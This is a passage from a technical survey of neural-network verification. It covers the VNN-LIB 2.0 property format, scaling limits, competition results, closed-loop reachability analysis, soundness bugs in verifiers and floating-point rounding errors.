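Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a revision that removes several of these limits. A file now begins by declaring one or more networks, with names, shapes and number types for their inputs and outputs. The core of the monotonicity property needs no joined network:

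```
(declare-network original
  (declare-input x real [1])
  (declare-output y real [1]))
(declare-network second
  (equal-to original)
  (declare-input x2 real [1])
  (declare-output y2 real [1]))
(assert (<= x[0] x2[0]))
(assert (< y2[0] y[0]))
```

The last two lines describe the counterexample, in which the input rises or stays the same and the output falls. A real file would also limit the range of both inputs. The phrase "equal-to" marks both declarations as the same model, so the verifier can share bounds between them. A related phrase, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

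The new version also allows several input and output tables, as well as conditions on hidden layers. Input and output names no longer have to match those in the ONNX file, because the verifier matches them by order. An engineer can therefore export a network again without editing its properties. However, a property has to refer to hidden layers by their ONNX names.

VNN-LIB's developers wrote a formal syntax and semantics for it and checked their consistency in Agda, a program for machine-checked proofs. This gives tool developers a common reference, but an incomplete one, because VNN-LIB relies on ONNX to define the meaning of the network, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related use, but by 2026 it had not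 announced a release date.

Version 2.0 still has no quantifiers or references to data sets, so engineers must still negate requirements by hand and generate files by script. Its arithmetic is limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication. LinearizeNN's property could now be written directly in the file, but ml4acopf would still need its extra layers for the sines and cosines.

A verifier may also not accept every requirement that the format can express. The standard lets a tool declare that it supports only single-network properties, which makes it easier for developers to adopt version 2.0 in stages. An engineer with a monotonicity requirement should check whether the verifier has this limit before discarding the joined network.

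By mid-2026, several leading teams had committed to the new version, and its developers expected benchmarks in the new format at that year's competition. Free parsing libraries reduce the work of upgrading a verifier. Daggitt reports that they run 2 to 1,000 times faster than the parsers in some existing tools.

### From physical units to network inputs

Even with version 2.0, a property describes the numbers that enter and leave the network, while a safety requirement usually concerns distances, speeds or switch positions. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

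ACAS Xu converts a distance in feet to a network input by subtracting 19,791 and dividing by 60,261, so 1,500 feet becomes −0.3035. These constants belong to the network but do not appear in the property file. If a team retrained the network and subtracted 20,000 instead, the old file would still load without an error, but its distance interval would now mean about 1,709 to 2,009 feet, which leaves out most of the required range.

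Discrete inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a switch is either off (0) or on (1). The engineer can write "0 or 1", but every such choice adds to the work of verification, and ten switches have 1,024 combinations. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the usual solution is to allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. A proof over the interval is still valid, since the interval contains both switch positions. But a counterexample may have the switch at 0.97, which cannot occur, and the engineer then has to find out whether the property also fails with the switch at 0 or 1. ACAS Xu largely avoids this problem because it uses the previous advisory to select a network, not as an input to the network.

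Camera images have no conversion formula, so pixel intervals cannot express "the aircraft is two metres left of the centre line". LinearizeNN adds a second network that generates images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the environment, and passes them to the controller. Position and heading error are inputs to the combined network, so an engineer can state a requirement about them. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these resemble what the camera will see.

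### Languages and editors for properties

Several projects let engineers write requirements at a higher level and produce the verifier's input automatically.

DNNV, now largely unmaintained, has a property language based on Python and translates both the property and the network for each verifier it runs. This saves work for teams comparing tools, but each verifier still has to support the translated network.

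CAISAR's language comes from WhyML, an established language for program verification. A CAISAR specification can name several networks and load a data set, so a single file can require robustness around every picture in the data set. CAISAR translates the specification into VNN-LIB, so it can use the leading verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both CAISAR and Vehicle, say that CAISAR's language is limited in how it can combine definitions. Its types also do not record the size of a network's input, so some mismatches appear only when the program runs.

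Vehicle does check sizes before verification starts. Of the eight existing tools that Cordeiro and colleagues compare, it is also the only one that addresses the embedding gap. The user writes the requirement in physical terms, along with the functions that convert inputs and outputs, and Vehicle's compiler derives the property over the network's numerical inputs and outputs. For ACAS Xu, the scaling constants would be part of the specification, where a reviewer could see them. Vehicle can also pass a proven property to Agda for use in a proof about the whole system. Its main disadvantage is that it connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR and cannot combine several of them.

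Graphical editors help engineers who do not want to learn a specification language. In CoCoNet, the user draws or imports a network, enters limits for its inputs and outputs in a dialog box, and saves the result as ONNX and VNN-LIB files. VNN-COMP has recommended CoCoNet to participants for reading and converting files. The 2023 version handles only feed-forward networks, and users must write formulas by hand for requirements beyond simple limits.

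NeVer2, from the same research group, adds training and verification. Demarchi and colleagues acknowledge that its properties cannot express the equivalence of two networks. In their tests, NeVer2 was usually slower than α,β-CROWN but faster than NNV. Both editors make the ACAS Xu form much easier to use but don't extend it far, so they would suit the cruise-control engineer better than one who has to prove monotonicity.

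### A camera-guided robot as a test of the whole chain

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes how a university team took a new application through all these steps. The team built a track from LEGO road plates and took 385 pictures of it with a small robot's camera. For each picture, the network had to output the two coordinates of the centre of the path, which the robot uses to calculate its motor settings.

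The team designed the network with verification in mind. They reduced the pictures from 224 by 224 colour pixels to 112 by 112 grey ones and used a network with about 234,000 parameters. They trained one version normally and another with a penalty for breaking the robustness property. The penalty made the network satisfy the property far more often in tests but could not guarantee it.

The property was local robustness, with ε as the limit on the change to each pixel and δ as the limit on the movement of each output coordinate. The team then tried to prove it with several tools:

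| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Unsuitable for regression without modification |
| BaB, through DNNV | Error: unsupported computation |
| Reluplex, through DNNV | Error: unsupported computation |
| ERAN, through DNNV | Unknown, after about 5 seconds |
| nnenum, through DNNV | Error without an explanation |
| NNV | Output limits too wide to be useful |

α,β-CROWN was difficult to use because the network predicts numbers (regression) instead of choosing a class. VNN-LIB 1.0 can express this property. The engineer runs the network on the original picture, notes the two coordinates and defines a counterexample as an output in which either coordinate is more than δ above or below its original value. α,β-CROWN also entered every benchmark in the 2025 competition, including Collins Aerospace's regression networks. The obstacle in 2024 was therefore probably the interface and its ready-made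 examples, not the method of proof. Bukhari and colleagues observe that most of the examples supplied with verification tools concern classification.

DNNV should have made it easy to try other verifiers, but its outdated requirements made installation difficult, and the team managed to install only four of its verifiers. The "unsupported computation" errors probably came from the network's max-pooling and tanh layers.

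NNV accepted the network and returned limits for the two coordinates. With ε = 0.001, the limits on the normally trained network's horizontal coordinate were 9 and 107, in a picture 112 pixels wide. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level. With ε = 0.01, the limits covered the whole picture. The limits were no narrower for the network with the robustness penalty, even though it had performed much better in tests.

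These wide limits may mean that the network is sensitive to small changes, as Bukhari and colleagues interpret them, or that NNV overestimated the range of outputs, as the interval calculation did for the absolute-value network. Searching for pictures that actually move the prediction that far would help to show which explanation is right.

The project therefore ended without a proof for either network. A successful proof would have covered small changes to pictures the team had already taken, but the real requirement is that the robot stays on the track. The team suggests labelling the left and right edges of the path as well as its centre, which would allow more meaningful requirements, such as that the predicted centre always lies between the edges.

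## How far formal tools scale

A verifier that accepts both the network and the property can still run out of time or return "unknown". The number of parameters, the usual measure of a network's size, is a poor guide to when this will happen. The difficulty of a proof depends more on how many ReLUs the verifier cannot determine in advance to be active or inactive, how many inputs can vary and by how much, and how tight the tool's bounds are.

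### What makes a proof expensive

A ReLU makes verification harder only if its input can be either negative or positive. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x − 1). If x lies between 0.6 and 0.7, then 2x − 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the ReLU may output zero or pass its input on, and the verifier has to allow for both.

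With n undecided neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off", or about a billion for n = 30. Branch and bound usually examines far fewer, because one good bound can settle a whole group of combinations. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very steep growth in running time in the worst case.

A tool can also split the range of each input and check the resulting boxes separately. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. Halving each range four times gives 16 pieces per input and 16⁵ = 1,048,576 boxes, which a computer can work through if the network is small. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range just once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. Input splitting is therefore infeasible when every pixel can change, so tools split neurons instead.

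The number of boxes depends only on the inputs that the property allows to vary. If all but two of the 3,072 values are fixed, halving the range of each remaining input four times gives 256 boxes.

Larger input sets are harder to verify because a wider range leaves more neurons undecided. In the example above, the neuron is undecided for x in [0.4, 0.7] but not for x in [0.6, 0.7]. A verifier may prove robustness around an image in seconds for a small ε but time out on the same image for a larger one.

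Loose bounds make these problems worse, and the looseness can grow with depth. Suppose one layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next layer does the same to the results. The final outputs are 2a and 2b, so if a and b lie in [−1, 1], the outputs lie in [−2, 2]. Plain interval bounds give [−2, 2] after the first layer and [−4, 4] after the second. After ten such layers, the true range is [−32, 32], but the interval bounds are [−1024, 1024]. Linear bounds would be exact in this example because it contains no ReLUs. In a real network, every undecided ReLU adds some error to the linear bounds, and later layers can magnify it.

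### Two Boeing networks

A 2021 trial shows that parameter count is a poor guide to how far formal tools scale. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied Venus, a sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks, to two networks that Boeing had developed. The parameter counts below follow from the layer sizes in the paper.

| | Image classifier | Collision predictor |
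|---|---|---|
| Task | Label an object as a vehicle, a person or something new | Predict whether a landing aircraft will collide with another vehicle |
| Inputs | 195,075 (255 by 255 pixels, three colours) | 8 (position, heading and speed of both) |
| Neurons | About 100,000 | 257 |
| Parameters | About 10,300 | About 17,800 |
| Average time for a proof | 2,500 seconds or more | About 0.1 seconds |

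The image classifier has fewer parameters because a convolution applies the same few weights at every position in the image. But each position still produces its own neurons, and the verifier has to bound them all.

Venus translates the network and the property into constraints for the solver Gurobi. At first it could not even write down the constraints for the image classifier without running out of memory or time. The team had to rewrite this step to exploit the fact that a neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the layer before. They then checked local robustness around 20 pictures, with a limit of two hours for each:

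| Allowed change per pixel value (ε) | Proven | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proofs are weaker than they look. An ordinary digital picture stores 256 levels for each colour. If the network receives these as numbers from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, so the two smaller values of ε are too small to reach any other picture that a camera could store. Only ε = 0.01 is large enough, and Venus proved nothing at that value. The counterexamples were more useful. In one, changing each value by at most 0.01 made the classifier report a vehicle as a new kind of object.

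The collision predictor was easy to analyse, although it ends in a sigmoid, which Venus does not support. The system rejects a landing when the predicted probability of a collision exceeds 0.75. The sigmoid outputs 0.75 when its input is ln 3 (about 1.10), so the team removed the sigmoid and compared its input with ln 3 instead.

They tested 50 safe situations and 50 that led to a collision. With ε = 1.5, the largest change they tried, Venus proved robustness for all the safe situations and 45 of the collision situations. The five violations may not all be faults, because a large enough change can turn a collision into a situation where the aircraft really would pass safely. The team also varied one input at a time and found that the predictions were most sensitive to the speed of the other vehicle. An engineer could use this result to decide how accurately to measure that speed.

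### How faster bounds and training move the limit

Venus ran on a ten-core processor in 2021. The leading tools now compute linear bounds on graphics processors, which can bound many pieces of a split problem in parallel. This helps a great deal, but in the worst case each undecided neuron still doubles the number of pieces. A processor a thousand times faster could then handle only about ten more undecided neurons in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

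Tighter bounds can save more work than faster hardware because they remove the need for some splits. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN makes its linear bounds as tight as possible by adjusting their slopes, both in the hidden layers and at the output. It also adds cutting planes, extra constraints that tighten the estimate. For smaller networks, it can pass these bounds to a constraint solver of the kind Venus uses.

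The largest networks in VNN-COMP are now far larger than Boeing's. α,β-CROWN and ACT, a framework from the University of New South Wales, both entered a 2026 benchmark based on VGG-16, a standard image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A tool can enter a benchmark without solving it, and a benchmark's author can keep a huge network manageable by letting only a few inputs change or by choosing a tiny ε. The time limits in one benchmark can total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 100 properties allows an average of at most 3.6 minutes each, compared with two hours per picture in the Boeing trial. A project that can run a verifier for a week may get further than the competition results suggest.

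Engineers can also train a network so that it is easier to verify. A benchmark in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that analyse control systems, is used to compare two controllers that steer a simulated robot around an obstacle to a goal. One controller had ordinary training, while the other was trained using whole sets of inputs rather than single points. Both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons and the same number of parameters.

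*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports verification results for an ordinary controller and a specially trained one. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the specially trained one. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control systems, took 135 and 22 seconds, respectively. JuliaReach could verify only the specially trained controller.

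Such training does not always help. The robustness penalty that Bukhari and colleagues used for their LEGO-track robot did not tighten NNV's output bounds. Training on whole sets may work better because it optimizes the network for the tight bounds that the verifier needs.

### Collins Aerospace's maintenance network

ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, tested formal methods on a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. In their April 2023 report, the partners concluded that formal methods could provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools needed to scale better, especially for networks with many inputs.

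*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes how Collins Aerospace made the problem manageable. The requirements are global, meaning they should hold for every possible input. The team replaced each one with local properties around the points in the test data set, then combined incomplete verification with a search for counterexamples by simulation. *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), about a trial at Airbus, also reports shorter run times from combining methods.

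Proving every local property would still not cover the inputs between the test points. The team hopes that the points represent all inputs well enough, but left a mathematical bound on the resulting error for future work. The final argument therefore depends partly on the quality of the test data, as ordinary testing does.

Kirov and Rollini (2024) explain in *Benchmark* that the company also published its networks, properties and test data so that others could measure how well their tools scale. The set contains three convolutional networks of different sizes. Kaulen and colleagues describe the robustness properties, which change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties shift values by 5% to 20%. Restricting the changes to 16 inputs makes a large difference, because halving the range of each once gives 65,536 boxes, however many inputs the network has.

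VNN-COMP still uses this benchmark. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the same three networks and ranges as the 2025 report, so the problem has stayed the same while the tools have improved. The networks use only convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLU, which the leading tools handle well. ForMuLA's warning about scale now applies mainly to larger networks and to properties that let many more inputs change.

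In a May 2023 talk, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Collins Aerospace engineer Cofer (2023) suggested that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs might satisfy even aviation's highest assurance level, but that networks that process images could not yet do so.

Cofer's example of a small network was another collision-avoidance system from Boeing, which engineers had analysed with Marabou. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended. Cofer pointed out that a team could also test some networks of this size so finely that few gaps remain between test points, which makes testing an alternative to formal proof even where proof works best.

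### Abinsula's rear-view mirror

Abinsula, an Italian technology company, wanted to verify a network for an electronic rear-view mirror. The system has four cameras, each recording 1920 by 1080 pixel images, and would warn the driver about what is behind the car. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Eramo, Fanni and colleagues (2022) considered YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, close to ideal for the task.

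They compared YOLO's 109 convolutional layers with the 11 in the VNN-COMP 2021 benchmarks and concluded, without running a verifier on YOLO, that the tools were far from able to handle it. A layer count is weak evidence by itself, for the same reason as a parameter count. But a full-size colour frame contains more than six million numbers, so the conclusion was almost certainly right at the time.

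The team planned to try three workarounds:

- Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little. It leaves the verifier with fewer neurons, but the car then has to use the pruned network.
- Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. This saves memory, but the number of neurons stays the same, so it does not necessarily make a proof easier.
- Verifying only part of the network gives a smaller problem and leaves the rest unproven.

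Later tools have come closer to handling this application, but they still fall short. The cut-down YOLOv2 detector in VNN-COMP takes far smaller images than Abinsula's cameras record. An engineer with Abinsula's requirements would still have to rely mainly on testing.

### Networks inside a control loop

A controller's output affects what it will measure next. If a cruise controller brakes too late, the distance to the car in front shrinks, and the controller then has to respond to the shorter distance. A proof that the acceleration always lies between −3 and 1 does not show that the car avoids a collision. To show that, a tool has to analyse the controller together with the plant, which is the system being controlled.

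The usual method is to compute reachable sets, meaning sets that contain every state the system could be in at a given time:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range of distances and speeds.
2. Bound the controller's output for every state in the set.
3. Use the plant's equations to bound the states at the next control step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the period of interest.

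If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for that period. The sets must also cover the time between control steps, when the plant keeps moving.

Overestimates can build up quickly because each step starts from the result of the last. Suppose a controller measures x and outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u, so the state halves at every step. If x starts in [−1, 1], u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and plain interval arithmetic places the next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the interval reaches about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001. The error arises because interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, although u always opposes x. CROWN-Reach tracks such dependence by combining linear bounds for the network with polynomial approximations of the plant.

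Formal tools also face a theoretical limit. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) proves that when a ReLU network acts in an environment that can react in more than one way, whether the system can ever reach a given state is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question in every case. The question becomes decidable if the number of steps is fixed, though answering it can still take an enormous amount of computation. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks all have a fixed duration, from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

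### How the plant model affects the verdict

A closed-loop proof depends on the equations for the plant, and small differences in them can reverse the result. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The controller of a pendulum takes a measurement every 0.05 seconds and holds its output until the next one. The tool immrax cannot model this, so it assumes that the controller reacts continuously. Four tools proved that the pendulum enters its safe range in time and stays there, but immrax found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different systems, so an engineer has to know which system matches the real controller.

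Human behaviour can be part of the plant too. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow most advisories with several different accelerations. The requirement covers every choice. Tools that cannot handle them all may use one of two simplifications, in which the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

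For an aircraft that starts with a climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA proves safety when the pilot chooses the middle acceleration but finds a violation when the pilot chooses the worst one. JuliaReach analyzed only the middle choice, so its "proven" result for this case does not establish the requirement. Even a proof with the worst choice at each step is incomplete, because a pilot who picks a milder acceleration first may receive different advice later and end up closer to the intruder.

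### Results of ARCH-COMP in 2025 and 2026

Five tools took part in 2025. All but NNV returned in 2026, and the 12 benchmarks stayed the same. The table gives the 2026 results, except for NNV, whose results are from 2025. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proven | Proven | Proven | Proven | Proven |
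| Cart with rotating weight (3 controllers) | 3 proven | 3 proven | 3 proven | 2 proven | 3 proven |
| Unicycle model of a car | Proven | Proven | Proven | – | Unknown |
| VerticalCAS (8 simplified cases) | 3 proven, 5 violated | 3 proven, 5 violated | 2 proven, 2 violated | – | 3 proven, 5 violated |
| Single pendulum | Proven | Proven | Proven | Violated | Proven |
| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | 1 violated, 1 unknown | 1 proven, 1 violated | 1 proven, 1 violated | – | Unknown |
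| Airplane | Violated | Violated | Violated | – | Violated |
| Attitude control | Proven | Proven | Proven | Violated | Unknown |
| Quadrotor | Proven | Proven | Unknown | – | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Unknown | – | Unknown |
| Robot navigation (2 controllers) | 2 proven | 2 proven | 1 proven | 1 proven | 1 proven |
| Pole on a cart | Proven for a smaller starting set | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |

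The entry for immrax on attitude control is doubtful. Both reports list the benchmark as violated, but the tool's developers say in the same reports that they verified it.

The best tool depends on the system. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and needed almost an hour. On the double pendulum, CORA could not prove or disprove a property that CROWN-Reach proved in 67 seconds and JuliaReach proved in 14 minutes. A team with a new controller should therefore try more than one tool before concluding that a proof is infeasible.

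Loose bounds often lead to splitting the starting set into more regions. For the single pendulum, NNV used 1,400 regions and took 99 seconds, while JuliaReach used 12 regions and took 4 seconds in 2026. Violations are usually much quicker to find than proofs. All the tools that found the airplane's violation in 2026 did so in under seven seconds.

When a proof fails, developers sometimes shrink the starting set until it succeeds. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after its developers reduced the range of six variables by a factor of 100 each, so the proof covers one part in 10¹² of the original set's volume. For the pole on a cart, CORA's developers reduced the range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume. These results help developers improve their tools, but an engineer cannot use them as evidence for the original requirement.

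No tool has solved the docking benchmark for its full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety condition, a curved limit on speed that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, but that may be only part of the reason. CORA's reachable set grew out of control during the 40 seconds, although the simulated runs looked stable, so its bounds were too loose even before the safety condition was applied. The pole on a cart is probably difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps, compared with 50 for cruise control.

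None of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, so these systems are tiny by the standards of VNN-COMP. The returning tools settled essentially the same cases in 2026 as in 2025. The main improvement was in speed, after JuliaReach's developers reworked libraries that Julia compiler changes had slowed. JuliaReach's proof for one of the carts, for example, now takes 66 seconds instead of 232.

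Safety certificates like those in the cersyve benchmark avoid the need to analyze long chains of steps. A certificate describes a set of safe states, and the verifier has to show that one control step from anywhere in the set leads back into it. If it can, the system stays safe for as long as it runs, and errors don't accumulate over hundreds of steps. But the engineer first has to find a suitable set.

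## When a tool's verdict can be wrong

A verifier that finishes in time can still return a wrong verdict. It may contain a bug, the product may run a program that differs from the model the verifier analysed, or rounding may change a calculation's result. False proofs are the main concern, because an engineer can usually detect a false "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample.

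### Bugs in verifiers

At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. These results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

The competition was unlikely to catch the error because it detects a false proof mainly when another tool finds a counterexample to the same property, and no tool found one in this benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark also excluded most of the properties for which a standard attack (a search that repeatedly adjusts the input to worsen the output) finds a counterexample. Another image benchmark kept some violated properties, about 18% of the total, so that false proofs could be detected.

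Zhou and colleagues built a set of test problems with known counterexamples and found a second bug, in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The bug affected average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its average. The library assumed that each window starts where the previous one ends. If a network's windows overlapped, the library computed wrong bounds without a warning.

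The test set contained 20 false properties of networks with average pooling. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly reported ten of them as proved when splitting on neurons. An engineer who ran both tools as a cross-check would have seen them agree, because both used the same faulty library code. The library's developers have since fixed the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the fix.

The 2023 version of Marabou also wrongly verified 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers and 10 of 18 false properties of networks that use tanh. Its developers suspect its connection to the Gurobi solver, but nobody has established the cause. The 2024 version made no such errors, although it no longer accepted the vision transformers.

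### Test problems with known answers

To plant a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues choose a point near the edge of the allowed input region and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. Throughout training, they also attack the network and teach it to classify correctly every other point the attack finds. These aims conflict because fixing one point can break another, so they also reuse points from the previous 300 rounds.

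After training, they run much stronger attacks and discard any planted counterexample the attacks find. The final set has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies correctly, which explains why a search usually misses them. Each network also comes with ordinary properties, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

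A verifier can pass this test by being too slow to reach a verdict. Most of the time, the tools neither found the hidden counterexample nor claimed a proof within the 100-second limit. PyRAT, for example, made no false claim, but it also found none of the counterexamples and proved only a quarter of the ordinary properties for the simplest convolutional networks. The absence of false proofs is most informative for a verifier that proves many true properties of similar networks.

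SAT ReLU, a benchmark from the University of Manchester, takes its answers from logic. Its author generates formulas over true-or-false variables and knows in advance whether some assignment makes each formula true. A small ReLU network then represents the formula, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Take the condition "a or b or not c", which fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1. For inputs of 0 or 1, the neuron

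ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. A network with one such neuron per condition can therefore detect whether all the conditions hold. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, it can also compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 but positive in between.

Half of the benchmark's 100 problems have a counterexample and half do not, so it can expose both kinds of wrong verdict. But its networks are fully connected with a single hidden layer, so it would never have run the faulty average-pooling code and could not have revealed that bug.

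Developers can also look for errors inside the verifier. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the bounds it computed. Once a test exposes a bug, the tool DelBugV can shrink the network that triggers it, which makes the faulty code easier to find.

### How rounding changes a result

Computers usually store a network's numbers in 32-bit floating point, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and

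(100000000 + 1) − 100000000 = 0

If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1. In floating point, unlike in exact arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result.

The same numbers can mislead a verifier. Consider the network

y = ReLU(x + 100000000) − 100000000

with x between 0 and 1, and the property that y is at most 0.5. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so the property is false. A verifier that calculates in 32 bits and ignores rounding would find that y is always 0 and report "proven". If the product runs the network in 64 bits, an input of 0.9 produces an output of about 0.9. If the product uses 32 bits, the property does hold there, and a verifier with exact arithmetic would report a counterexample that never occurs in practice.

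A careful verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In this example, the upper limit on x + 100,000,000 becomes 100,000,008, so y lies in [0, 8]. These bounds are too wide to prove the property, but they are correct. PyRAT's developers claim this protection for calculations on ordinary processors but, as of 2026, not on graphics processors. The description of α,β-CROWN in the competition reports lists 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but does not mention protection against rounding errors.

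Trained networks rarely contain numbers as extreme as 100,000,000, though an attacker could insert them to get a harmful network through verification. Rounding also matters with ordinary values. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a cheap substitute for the sigmoid:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

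In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases when x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.0000029 gives about 0.93749994. The error comes from adding 1 to x in the denominator. Above 16, 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below it, so the computer rounds 16.0000029 up to 16.0000038. The numerator is not rounded up, so the quotient comes out slightly too small.

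A proof that SoftSign is monotonic would be correct in exact arithmetic but false for the program. The error of 0.00000006 would hardly matter in most controllers. It is harder to determine whether such errors stay small across a whole network, and Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which the errors were large enough to invalidate many proofs from existing verifiers.

### Differences between the model and the product

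Rounding depends on details that the ONNX file does not contain. A library can compute a convolution by several methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but add numbers in different orders. The C language lets each mathematical library round functions such as tanh and the exponential differently. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation for some operators refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for implementation details.

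The deployed program can also differ from the verified network for reasons other than the order of additions. An engineer who rewrites the network in C for a small processor may make a mistake in a loop or convert a number to a type that cannot hold it. A conversion error in conventional software has destroyed a $370 million rocket. A verifier that reads only the ONNX file cannot detect errors in the C code.

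### Incorrect results at VNN-COMP 2025

The VNN-COMP organisers found in 2025 that some counterexamples depended on the machine. They checked each one by running the network on the reported input, and some inputs that broke the property on the verifier's machine did not break it on the machine used for checking. The machines probably added the same numbers in different orders, which was enough to move an output very close to the limit from one side to the other.

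The organisers therefore published two sets of results. For the first, they accepted a counterexample only if its output broke the property exactly. For the second, they also accepted one whose output fell short of breaking the property by up to 0.000001. The table shows how many main-track results they counted as incorrect under each rule.

| Tool | Exact rule | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
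| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

These numbers include cases in which a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. The property may be false in some of those cases, so the numbers are not counts of proven bugs. SobolBox, which cannot prove a property, accounts for most of the entries.

From the first column to the second, each tool's count of incorrect results rose by exactly as much as its count of accepted proofs fell. The additional incorrect results therefore seem to be "proven" verdicts contradicted by counterexamples that passed only because of the tolerance.

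Some of those proofs may have been correct. In the absolute-value network, where x ranges from −1 to 1, y never exceeds 1, so the property that y is at most 1 has no counterexample. But x = 1 gives an output of exactly 1, which is within the tolerance, so a sound verifier would lose points for correctly reporting that the property holds.

The choice of rule changed only the fifth and sixth places in the ranking, according to Wu's (2025) message to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. The choice matters more to an engineer whose property holds by a tiny margin, because the verdict may then depend on the processor.

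Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise that the organisers adopted for 2026. A counterexample's input must meet its conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. The organisers also fixed the software versions used for checking. This makes the results repeatable, but a borderline counterexample may still fail in other software.

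Agate's faulty counterexamples dominated the 2026 count. Of the other tools, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10, while SobolBox, CORA and α,β-CROWN had one or two each. A higher count does not always mean a tool has become worse. The reports for both years list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so the rise in its incorrect results from 5 to 94 may come from new benchmarks and rules.

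Five tools had no incorrect results in 2026. One was vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months, mainly using an AI coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems and finished second. This is encouraging evidence about AI-written verifiers, but the competition only detects errors that another tool's counterexample exposes. The organisers were still considering whether to score tools against the known answers in benchmarks such as SAT ReLU.

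### Verifying the code itself

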